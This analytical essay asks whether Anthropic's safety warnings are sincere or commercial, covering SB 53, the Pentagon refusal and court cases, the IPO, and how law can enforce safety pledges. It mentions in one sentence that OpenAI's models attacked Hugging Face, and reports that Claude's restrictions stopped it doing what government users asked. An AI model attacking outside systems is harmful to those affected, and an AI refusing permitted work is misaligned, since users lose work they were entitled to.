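In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay, quoted by 404 Media, in which Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Sacks also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

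Rules can favour large companies because much of the cost of complying doesn't depend on a company's size. Suppose a law costs every AI developer a hypothetical $10 million a year in lawyers, tests and reports. A company with $7 billion in annual revenue, roughly Anthropic's rate at the time, would spend 0.14% of its revenue on compliance, while a hypothetical startup with $50 million would spend 20%. The large company might gladly pay if the law kept a future competitor out of the market.

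Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The investor Reid Hoffman also defended the company, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

Amodei (2025) gave the most specific reply in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. SB 53, the California law that Anthropic had supported, makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols but exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that tens of thousands of startups were its customers, so damaging them "makes no sense for us".

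With the exemption, the startup in the example pays nothing, while a company just over the threshold pays 2% of its revenue. The law could still discourage a company from growing past it, but that is a much weaker barrier than the one Sacks described.

Sacks's charge also doesn't easily explain what the other large companies did. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53 openly, and OpenAI reportedly pressured the law's supporters with legal threats, according to The Decoder. If the law had protected established companies from newcomers, OpenAI should have wanted it too. A defender of the charge could say that the law targeted Anthropic's large rivals, because Anthropic had had a published safety framework since 2023 and would find it easier to comply. But OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had all promised in Seoul to publish similar documents, so the law would have been little extra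 burden for them if they intended to keep that promise.

Amodei told KQED that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition". He was open about a reputational motive for favouring an exemption that also had a good public justification.

Other critics say that Anthropic wants too little regulation. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, treats support for regulation as part of the company's brand and writes that it opposed SB 1047, an earlier California bill, and then endorsed the "far weaker" SB 53. But Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that in August 2024, after lawmakers had made changes to SB 1047 that Anthropic helped to shape, Amodei wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. The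 governor still vetoed the bill.

This history counts against Sacks's view. A company that wanted to burden its small competitors with paperwork would have welcomed the precise tests in the first version of SB 1047, but Amodei told KQED that they were too rigid for such a fast-moving field. The history fits Lansing's view better, because SB 53 required little that Anthropic wasn't already doing. The two views predict opposite behaviour, so a critic who uses whichever one fits the latest bill is making a claim that can't be tested.

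Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026 and said an AI regulator would be like the DMV, the American driver-licensing office notorious for its queues. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" and help smaller ones. Kahn, who covers AI for Fortune, sides mostly with Amodei. He compares AI rules to food safety rules, which he accepts are probably easier for big restaurant chains than for family restaurants. But San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the rules.

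The best evidence that Anthropic shapes rules in its own interest is its draft federal bill, which leaked in October 2026 after the company had shared it with a few congressional offices. The bill would have overridden some state laws on AI safety and required the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before blocking a dangerous model. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) objected that the government must be able to block a model first and argue afterwards. He wrote that the company's approach "looks like choosing to prioritize their business interests".

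Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the power to halt a model could be abused and that courts should apply a meaningful standard. He said the company wanted to override state law only narrowly, and he promised to revise that part.

The draft is more revealing than a press release because Anthropic did not write it for the public. However, it doesn't support Sacks's theory. A high bar for blocking models and fewer state laws would benefit OpenAI and Google as much as Anthropic. If this was regulatory capture, it was on behalf of all the large developers. The bill was not entirely favorable to them, either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it stronger in some ways than a rival proposal in Congress and weaker in others, though he doubted it was better than passing nothing.

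### Does a reputation for safety pay?

Amodei and his critics agree that safety talk sells the product, at least to business customers. He told Fortune that putting safety first had assured corporate buyers that Anthropic's models were less risky than its competitors' (Gioino, 2026, *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*). This is a seller's account of why people buy, and he has reasons to give it even if it is wrong, because it flatters customers and encourages staff who care about safety.

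Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August 2026, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025. But the report Kahn cites for these figures attributes the growth to strong demand for the company's coding tools, and a business might choose Claude for the quality of its code without ever reading a safety policy. Revenue also kept growing after February, when Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause, which suggests that few customers had been paying for those particular commitments. When corporate buyers say they want a safe model, they may mean one that keeps their data private and doesn't embarrass them.

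Researchers can't separate these explanations using total revenue. A better test would be to offer similar groups of buyers the same model at the same price, give each group a different safety record for it, and compare how many in each group choose it. If that isn't possible, researchers could compare the change in a company's sales after a pledge with the change over the same period at a rival that made none.

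The evidence on recruitment has the same weakness. Amodei has said that many recruits came because of Anthropic's responsible practices, but they also joined a company whose shares have made its staff rich. NPR puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, or at most about $17 million if the total includes the seven founders' stakes. The best evidence that safety matters to recruits would be people who turned down more money elsewhere to work at Anthropic. A reputation for safety can also attract people who resign publicly when they think the company has fallen short, as the researcher who left in September did.

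Many members of the public distrust AI, but the effect on sales is much less clear. Gioino cites a Gallup survey in which nearly half of Americans under 30 said AI does more harm than good, a sharp increase from the year before. In a Quinnipiac poll, more than three-quarters of Americans said they trusted AI only rarely or sometimes. Use of AI kept rising anyway, which suggests that many people don't act on their distrust. Both polls were about AI in general, so they can't show whether anyone picks one chatbot over another because its maker seems careful.

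Share prices offer a more direct measure, because investors put money on their opinions. However, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded when they made their joint pledges in 2023 and 2024, so researchers could not run the kind of event study they have used for product recalls. Google, Meta and Microsoft were publicly traded, but they are so large and do so much else that a small effect from an AI pledge would be hard to detect.

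### What investors asked for before the share offering

Anthropic's listing forced investors to consider its warnings when valuing the company, and several people with influence over public money asked it to slow down first. In mid-October 2026, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, urged Anthropic to pause its plans for an offering that could value it at $2 trillion. Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* reports that he wanted the company to resolve concerns about its governance, safety and pace of development first. Levine oversees public pension funds, which are large buyers of shares. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic opened talks with him within days.

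On 10 November SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, published a letter urging prospective investors to be cautious about Anthropic's share offering. The group had earlier asked Morgan Stanley, one of the banks handling the sale, to postpone it. Officials from five Democratic-led states then pressed Anthropic to explain how it could warn of catastrophe and still sell shares, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic上市前遭质疑 美国五州民主党官员要求提高透明度* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

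These appeals are mixed evidence for the idea that a safety brand attracts capital. Levine and SOC Investment Group treated safety as a financial matter, as the theory predicts, but Anthropic's reputation had not satisfied them. If anything, its warnings had prompted the state officials' question. The company talked to Levine and then went ahead about five weeks after his letter. These critics may not represent investors in general, because they all had other reasons to speak up. The officials answer to voters, and SOC Investment Group also campaigns on labour rights.

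### What the offering shows about the price of a safety brand

Anthropic's offering raised a record $81.3 billion, and a private sale of shares brought in another $26 billion. Hiscott and Hendrycks give the initial valuation as $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion at a funding round in May. Anthropic had warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society", so such warnings evidently don't stop a company from raising enormous sums.

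It is hard to tell whether the safety brand raised the price, because the $1.5 trillion also reflected Anthropic's rapid growth, the quality of its models and general enthusiasm for AI. If the brand accounted for 1% of the total, it would be worth $15 billion, enough to pay for almost any safety programme. But no outsider could detect an effect of that size when estimates of the company's value had differed by $500 billion within six weeks. The final price was well below the $2 trillion mentioned in October, and a critic could attribute the gap to worries about safety, but the earlier figure was only a forecast.

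There is also no similar listed company to compare Anthropic with. Anthropic was the first company focused only on AI to list its shares, and OpenAI has delayed its plans to do so. Even if OpenAI lists, it will differ from Anthropic in its products, costs and ownership as well as its reputation.

Now that Anthropic's shares trade every day, researchers can at least watch how the price moves when the company makes a safety pledge, keeps one at a financial cost or has an accident. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that the price will react if the company makes safety decisions that are "bad for the bottom line". If he is right, investors may reward Anthropic for being known as cautious but punish it for acting cautiously. A company that wanted only investors' money would then talk about safety often and delay its products as little as possible.

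### When warnings put people off

Some people in the industry think the warnings do it more harm than good. In August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for adding to the public's dislike of AI, which he said was making business harder for AI companies and had provoked opposition to data centres. Amodei denied that warnings were the main cause. He called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and said the industry had not yet delivered the benefits it had promised, such as curing diseases.

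Gioino compares AI with air travel. The historian Richard Popp found that by the 1930s airlines had unwritten rules against advertisements showing mountains, night flying, large bodies of water or maintenance work, because each might make people think of a crash. Pan Am broke the taboo in the 1980s by advertising its security during a wave of threats against transatlantic flights. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Gioino thinks Amodei is making the same mistake, because he implies that AI is unsafe each time he links Anthropic with safety.

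The comparison has limits, since a passenger thinking about a crash fears for her own life, while a company buying software may welcome a frank discussion of what could go wrong. But it helps separate two messages that Anthropic has sent. Anthropic has said that its models are safer than OpenAI's, which is an obvious way to make money because it may win customers from OpenAI. It has also said that AI could end in catastrophe, though this has no obvious commercial benefit, since it may frighten customers away from both companies.

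Anthropic's views on safety have also angered the American government, most visibly in a dispute with the Pentagon. In June 2026 the administration cited national security and ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by shutting off both models for every customer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) traces the six months before the order back to a 19,000-word essay of warnings. The warnings may not have led to the order, since officials could have worried about the models' hacking skills without them. But a company that tells a government its product is dangerous can't count on getting only the rules it wants.

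The order was temporary, but it hurt Anthropic's standing as a supplier. It helped prompt the British government to study what the country would lose if cut off from the best American models. The damage to sales was harder to see, because Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in August.

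## The case that the concern is sincere

Warnings that frighten customers and anger governments are easier to explain if the people giving them are sincere. Those who take the AI companies' leaders at their word accept that a reputation for safety is worth money, but they argue that the fear is older than the companies and that at least one company has lost business rather than give up a limit it had set.

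### Fears older than the companies

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Alexander (2026) calls the cynical explanations "clearly false". He rejects the theories about advertising and regulatory capture, as well as the idea that companies talk about extinction to distract people from plagiarism and water use. His main evidence is that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and in many cases before there was an AI industry.

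The dates largely support him. In June 2011 Shane Legg, who had co-founded DeepMind the year before, told an interviewer on LessWrong that AI was his number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen. DeepMind had no product then, and Google did not buy it until 2014. In February 2015 Sam Altman, then running the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He and others announced OpenAI ten months later. In 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic, Dario Amodei was at Google and co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda for preventing accidents.

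Each statement has a weakness as evidence of sincerity. Legg already had investors, and at least one of them was worried about AI himself and may have liked Legg's statement. Altman may have had a new laboratory in mind when he wrote his. Amodei's paper discussed cleaning robots that knock over vases, so it shows a long-standing interest in safety but not a fear of extinction. Still, none of the three had a valuable AI business to protect at the time.

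Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. If so many people with no financial stake hold this view, it is not surprising that a company's founder does too. The survey can't show that any company made a pledge because of this view.

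Some of the companies' staff have also been concerned about AI's dangers for years. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes joining a philanthropic funder in 2019, where he worked on how soon advanced AI might arrive and how bad it might be. He moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. Ali (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who tests Anthropic's alignment work for weaknesses, said in September 2026 that people inside the company genuinely believe AI could kill all humans, and that the company still had no plan to solve the problem. He said this two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and it would be a strange thing to say to attract investors.

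A company that wanted only money might hire people who worry about safety for appearances, so their sincerity matters most where they run the company, as the founders do at Anthropic. Former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some of her sources said that personal conflict between Altman and Amodei also played a part. Anthropic also had a safety team before it had a product.

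### The race to the top

These founders then built the technology they feared. They justify this by arguing that somebody will build it anyway, and that a careful company among the leaders can influence the others in a way an outside critic can't. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted to show that careful development could succeed commercially and "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". This is the reasoning behind Amodei's "Race to the Top".

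Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rival companies could each pay $30 million a year for outside tests of their models. The first company starts testing and announces it, and customers and recruits worth $50 million a year leave the second company for the first. The second company can win back that $50 million by spending $30 million, so it starts testing too. Now neither company has an advantage, both are $30 million a year poorer, and all of their models get outside tests.

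If the first company had tested in secret, no customers would have moved and its rival would have had no reason to copy it. A sincere company that believes in the race to the top therefore has to publicise its precautions and build a reputation for them, so an outsider can't infer from its boasting that it cares only about its image.

When a rival copies a company's safety testing, a sincere company has got what it wanted, but one that tests only to win customers loses its advantage and would have preferred a precaution that was harder to copy. Amodei habitually sends recruits back to the companies they turned down to explain their choice, which helps those companies catch up. This fits sincere concern better than a wish for a distinctive brand, although a company worried about the industry's shared reputation would also want its rivals to improve.

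The argument has a limit. In the same example, the second company would accept losing the customers if the precaution cost $100 million instead of $30 million. This kind of competition can spread cheap, visible precautions, but it can't make rivals copy a long delay that costs billions. Rivals may also copy only the visible part of a precaution, for instance by hiring a tester and ignoring the results.

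In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) calls the company's strategy "deeply flawed" but accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, and that commercial success gives it much more influence over policy. Competitors' safety frameworks may be an example of such an improvement. OpenAI published one in December 2023, three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. However, the British government had asked leading companies for their safety policies in the autumn of 2023, so Anthropic wasn't the only influence.

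CA23's criticism concerns a later stage. CA23 interprets Anthropic's plan as building the most capable AI it can control before anyone else does, then pausing and using its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If so, Anthropic would have taken part in the race for years and gained only a few weeks in which to pause.

### Refusing the Pentagon

The clearest case of an AI company suffering consequences for a limit it had set began with a military contract. Anthropic had worked with the American military since June 2024 and was the first leading AI company to put models on the government's classified networks. It had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited the government from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which choose a target and fire without a human decision.

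Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, in a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products could endanger national security. He also said that no military contractor could do any business with it, according to *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a ‘Supply Chain Risk.’* (2026). In early March the department made the designation formal and ordered staff to remove Anthropic's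 products within 180 days.

Anthropic gave its reasons in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*. It did not think current models were reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, where mistakes would endanger soldiers and civilians, and it regarded mass domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. It supported all other lawful national security uses, but said that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on these two uses.

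Anthropic sued, and the courts disagreed about what the government had done. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that officials had illegally punished the company for criticising them. According to Fortune's *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance'* (2026), she wrote that they had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its models. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that Lin barred the administration from enforcing measures meant to cut the company off from the federal government.

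A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority accepted the department's worry that it could not rely on Claude. Anthropic's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation then under way. The majority also held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

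On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has overturned panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018.

Neither court had to decide why Anthropic refused. The appeals court's view implies that the company was harmed for keeping its two limits. But if Lin is right, it was harmed partly for defending them in public, and a quieter refusal might have hurt it less.

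### Losses and gains

Fortune's *Can Anthropic's CFO sell Wall Street on an AI firm* reports that the disputed contract was worth $200 million. Anthropic's executives described much larger losses to the court in March, and The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists their estimates, some of which overlap.

| Business affected | Executives' estimate |
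|---|---|
| Existing and expected contracts with the department | loss of more than $150 million in annual revenue |
| All public-sector customers | more than $500 million in annual revenue at risk |
| Defence contractors and others who depend on the department | loss of 50% to 100% of the revenue from them |
| A partner that switched to a rival's model for a drug regulator's project | loss of more than $100 million in expected revenue |
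| Negotiations with financial institutions | about $180 million in deals disrupted |
| The whole company in 2026 | revenue lower by "multiple billions of dollars" |

The executives had a reason to give high estimates of the company's losses, because they needed to show serious harm to get a judge to block the designation. But some of the losses had already happened. One financial technology company had halved a $10 million contract because of the dispute, and more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic to express fear or doubt about being associated with it. Fortune (2026) reported that by June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, and that Hegseth boasted of having thrown the company out "forever".

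Yet Anthropic's growth sped up sharply. The company was worth $380 billion around the time of the dispute and $965 billion by late May, when it overtook OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Its revenue multiplied in the same period, though nobody has shown that the refusal contributed. The direct loss was also small, since the $150 million in department contracts was roughly 2% of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of 2025.

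### Was the refusal good publicity?

A cynic could say that Anthropic gave up a minor customer and received much admiration in return. Those who filed briefs on its side in the appeals court included 149 former judges, retired senior officers, civil liberties groups, Catholic theologians and a group of "values-led" investors. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed one in a personal capacity. Anthropic tries to recruit people like them, and its own researchers may have felt the same way. If it had accepted Hegseth's terms, it could have lost staff who were worth far more than $200 million.

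Publicity could have been the motive only if Anthropic's leaders expected it to be worth more than the punishment. Their court filings suggest they didn't, since executives estimated that the dispute would cost the company billions. If the executives exaggerated, the estimates are weaker evidence of sacrifice, but they still don't show that anyone expected to profit.

The company's behaviour afterwards was also odd for a publicity campaign. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, published a week after the refusal, Amodei (2026) apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post about the dispute. He wrote that "it is not in our interest to escalate this situation", offered the military continued use of the models at nominal cost while it found replacements, and stressed how much the two sides had in common. A company seeking applause for its defiance would have had little reason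 to do any of this, but it would make sense for one that wanted to keep its limits and as much of its business as possible.

Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports Anthropic's autumn warning to investors that government actions could cost it revenue and damage its reputation. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports a further warning that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled. These warnings are only mild evidence that the dispute was still hurting the company's reputation, because companies list every risk they can think of in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

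Another explanation is that Anthropic miscalculated. After months of negotiation, its leaders may have believed that the department needed Claude too much to carry out its threats. That could explain the refusal of 26 February, but it doesn't explain so well why they held out once they knew the penalty. By then, though, the dispute was attracting worldwide attention and a retreat would have been humiliating, so even if they first refused out of conviction, they may have held out partly out of pride.

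OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's move against Anthropic. It had the same chance to win admiration by refusing and didn't take it, so the commercial case for refusing can't have been obvious. OpenAI's leaders may have cared just as much about the dangers but thought they could limit them better as a supplier.

On balance, the refusal is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will give up money for a principle. But the principles at stake were civil liberties and the reliability of weapons, and the company's objection to autonomous weapons applied only to today's models. Someone could hold both without believing that AI might destroy humanity.

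### Whether Anthropic acts on its beliefs

Nate Soares (So8res) argues that Anthropic's conduct doesn't make sense given what its leaders say they believe. They acknowledge a sizable chance that superintelligent machines will destroy humanity, and say they build AI anyway because they can't stop the race and can run it more safely than others. Soares is unsure whether that could ever be right, but he is confident that anyone who takes on such a responsibility has an even greater one to do everything possible "to *change the circumstances*" that seem to require it.

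By that standard, Amodei's evasive television interview in September is a serious failing, because it wasted a chance to warn a huge audience. Amodei changed the subject to the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, and insisted that Coxon wasn't mainly worried about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed this almost at once. Amodei's assurance that the risk was "not all that high" is also hard to reconcile with his own estimate, reported by Nolan, that AI has a 10% to 25% chance of destroying humanity. Few people trying to warn the public about the end of humanity would describe even a 10% chance that way.

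Anthropic's defenders can point to its efforts to change the circumstances. By June, as Stan recounts, it had called for a coordinated industry-wide slowdown. Eleven days after Soares's article appeared, Amodei announced the six-week training delay. Soares could reply that a company that truly expected a catastrophe would have done far more, and sooner.

The disagreement depends on how one more competitor affects the risk of catastrophe, which nobody can measure. Suppose the risk would be 20% without Anthropic, and that its example makes rivals more careful, which lowers the risk by two percentage points. Competition from its models also makes those rivals move faster. If the extra speed adds one point, the total is 19% and the founders were right to start the company. If it adds three, the total is 21% and they have made things worse. Two people who fear AI equally could reach opposite conclusions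 because they guess differently about these effects.

Soares's criticism is therefore compatible with sincere concern, and his title implies that Anthropic has ideals by accusing it of not living up to them. Mowshowitz also credits the company with bold stands, some "at substantial cost", but thinks its safety culture is inadequate for the problem. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic "is the most likely company to get everyone killed". They could believe that without doubting that its founders mean well.

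### When what pays also seems right

Sincere people can also persuade themselves that whatever benefits them is right. In the 1990s the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, with colleagues, gave students the same documents from a real lawsuit over a road accident and offered them a bonus for accurately predicting what the judge would award. Students told to argue for the injured man predicted a much larger sum than those told to argue for the driver. The gap was much smaller when students read the documents before they learned which side they were on.

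The founders' early statements are valuable for the same reason. Legg, Altman and Amodei concluded that AI could be dangerous before they had much to gain or lose from saying so. But they justify building AI with a second belief, that doing so themselves is the best response to the danger. The early warnings don't support that belief, and acting on it has made Anthropic's founders rich. Soares asks whether being paid billions of dollars changes the morality of taking part.

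Anthropic has a partial safeguard. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that can generally elect most of the directors. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, so they have less reason to deceive themselves. However, the founders together hold just over half of the votes on most other shareholder matters, and it isn't clear that the trust would overrule them on a decision worth billions.

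The Pentagon dispute is some evidence against self-deception, because Anthropic's leaders refused to give in even though they had ready excuses for doing so. They could have told themselves that the law already protected Americans from surveillance, and that the military was better off with a careful supplier than a careless one. The second excuse is close to the argument they use for building AI at all.

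In the same month, Anthropic's leaders made a different choice about a promise with much more at stake, dropping the company's commitments to pause unilaterally. The department's contracts brought in roughly 2% of revenue, while Anthropic could have lost its place among the leading companies during a long pause. A sincere company might well conclude that pausing alone is useless if its rivals carry on, but a company with that much to lose would also have a strong motive to believe this.

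## The case that enforcement matters more than motive

If a company's leaders can deceive themselves about their motives, outsiders have little hope of discovering them. Some observers conclude that outsiders shouldn't try. Motives are hidden and mixed, and they can change when a founder leaves or money runs short, so it is more useful to know what will happen to the company if it breaks its pledge. A mortgage lender doesn't need to know whether a borrower feels bound by his word, because it can take the house if he doesn't pay.

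In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) asks investors to find out "who can make an AI company miss its revenue target". He imagines a launch that customers are waiting for, a safety team that wants more tests and a finance chief who foresees a revenue shortfall that quarter. All of them may sincerely support responsible AI, but the delay will happen only if somebody has the authority to insist and the company can afford it. He suggests that boards calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch.

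A company that cares only about money will keep a pledge if

cost of keeping it < chance of punishment × size of punishment,

where the punishment includes lost goodwill as well as fines. Suppose that keeping a promise means a delay costing $500 million. If the fine for breaking it is $2 billion, the company will keep its word as long as it sees more than a one in four chance of having to pay. If the fine is $1 million, it will break its word even when it is certain to pay, unless the scandal would cost it far more. A sincere company would accept the delay in both cases, so with a large enough fine the public wouldn't need to know which kind of company it was dealing with.

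### Trust beyond explicit promises

Rosenstock agrees that outsiders can't detect intentions, but doubts that extracting promises and making them credible is the best response. Once people reward commitments, every company wants the benefit of making one without having to follow through. AI work is also so complex that outsiders may not be able to tell whether a company has kept its word. Rosenstock would therefore judge trustworthiness from a wider range of conduct, including what a company does in its ordinary business without meaning to send a message.

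The proposal uses a definition from the philosopher Karen Jones. A person is trustworthy in some matter if she is competent at it and would treat other people's reliance on her as a compelling reason to do what they expect. Outsiders can judge a company's competence fairly well from its past performance, but they have much more difficulty seeing whether other people's reliance on the company affects its decisions. Trying to find out raises the question of motive again.

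The argument is stronger on the limits of punishment. Rosenstock compares AI companies to students who hand in essays written by ChatGPT. A university can police the students, set work that teaches them something even if they use a chatbot, or help them want to learn. Policing alone turns students into adversaries, and companies that face only punishment will likewise keep looking for loopholes. Rosenstock prefers demands that make it rational for companies to behave well. Fines can do that too, but fining companies only for broken promises also makes it rational for them to promise very little.

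### What the law can punish

Several existing laws apply to what AI companies say and do about safety.

| Law | Who can enforce it | What it covers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal consumer law | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Unfair practices, and claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices | Orders to change conduct; fines mainly for breaking an earlier order |
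| State consumer law | State attorneys general; in California, also private parties who have lost money or property | Much the same | Court orders, refunds and fines; in California, up to $2,500 per violation |
| US securities law | Securities and Exchange Commission; investors who have lost money | False or misleading statements that would matter to a reasonable investor | Fines and damages |
| California's SB 53 | California's attorney general | Breaches of a large developer's own published framework; false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million per violation |
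| EU AI Act | European Commission | Duties to assess and reduce the most serious risks, whatever the company has promised | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can also order a model off the market |

Consumer and securities law mainly punish deception, and a company can break a promise without deceiving anyone. If it meant the promise at first and later dropped it openly, its original statement was true. Anthropic was open about dropping its commitments to pause, so a customer who signed up afterwards could hardly claim to have been misled about them. A company faces much more legal risk if it keeps advertising a safeguard that it has quietly stopped using.

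The FTC has turned broken promises into large fines before, though slowly. In 2012 it settled charges that Facebook had deceived users about their privacy, placing the company under an order. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion for violating that order. The agency is now investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Ruberry's *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026) notes that news of the investigation came out a day after technology leaders signed the self-regulatory accord at the White House. In October the agency demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic covering marketing materials, safeguards and security incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). With these documents, officials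 could compare what each company told customers with what it did.

To win a deception case, the FTC would have to show that a company's safety claim was likely to affect customers' choices. If Anthropic's safety brand sells its products, as critics say, that would help the agency meet this requirement. But if customers choose Claude only for the quality of its code, as the company's sales figures might suggest, a false claim about catastrophic risk could be legal under consumer law because it was unlikely to affect their choices.

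Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June for misrepresenting the safety of ChatGPT, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. It had other reasons to pause, including its models' attack on Hugging Face in July, so the lawsuit may not have caused the pause.

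### Vague optimism and misled investors

Investors can sue over a false statement of fact, but American courts dismiss claims about "puffery", meaning optimism so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected a suit against the health insurer Cigna because it thought the company's praise of its own integrity and commitment to following the rules was too general to mislead anyone. Courts would probably also treat Amodei's remark about Anthropic's "obsession with safety" as puffery. His report of a six-week training delay is different because it is either true or false.

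Anthropic's share sale made it easier for investors to sue. People who buy shares in a public offering can generally recover losses caused by a false statement in the S-1, the document that describes the company to investors, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For statements made elsewhere, they usually have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

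Sincerity does matter legally when a company states an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a company's share offering, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. But the company can be liable if it didn't hold the opinion, or if omitting facts made it misleading. A court would therefore have to ask whether an executive who called a model safe believed it, though not whether he said so to prevent harm or to please investors. Because lawyers can obtain emails and question witnesses under oath, a lawsuit is one of the few ways outsiders can learn what a company's leaders were thinking.

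Securities law protects the people who bought shares. If a company misled investors about a dangerous model and the model hurt somebody else, the damages in a securities case would go to the investors.

### Rules written for AI

SB 53 comes closest to making a pledge enforceable. Since January 2026, a large developer has had to comply with the framework it publishes under the law. The company still chooses what the framework contains, including its risk thresholds. It can also change the framework, even to weaken it, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

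A company can also decide which of its promises go into the legally binding document. Anthropic would not violate the law merely by breaking a promise that appears only in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Lying about the breach might violate it, because SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. The law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith, so a court would again have to consider sincerity.

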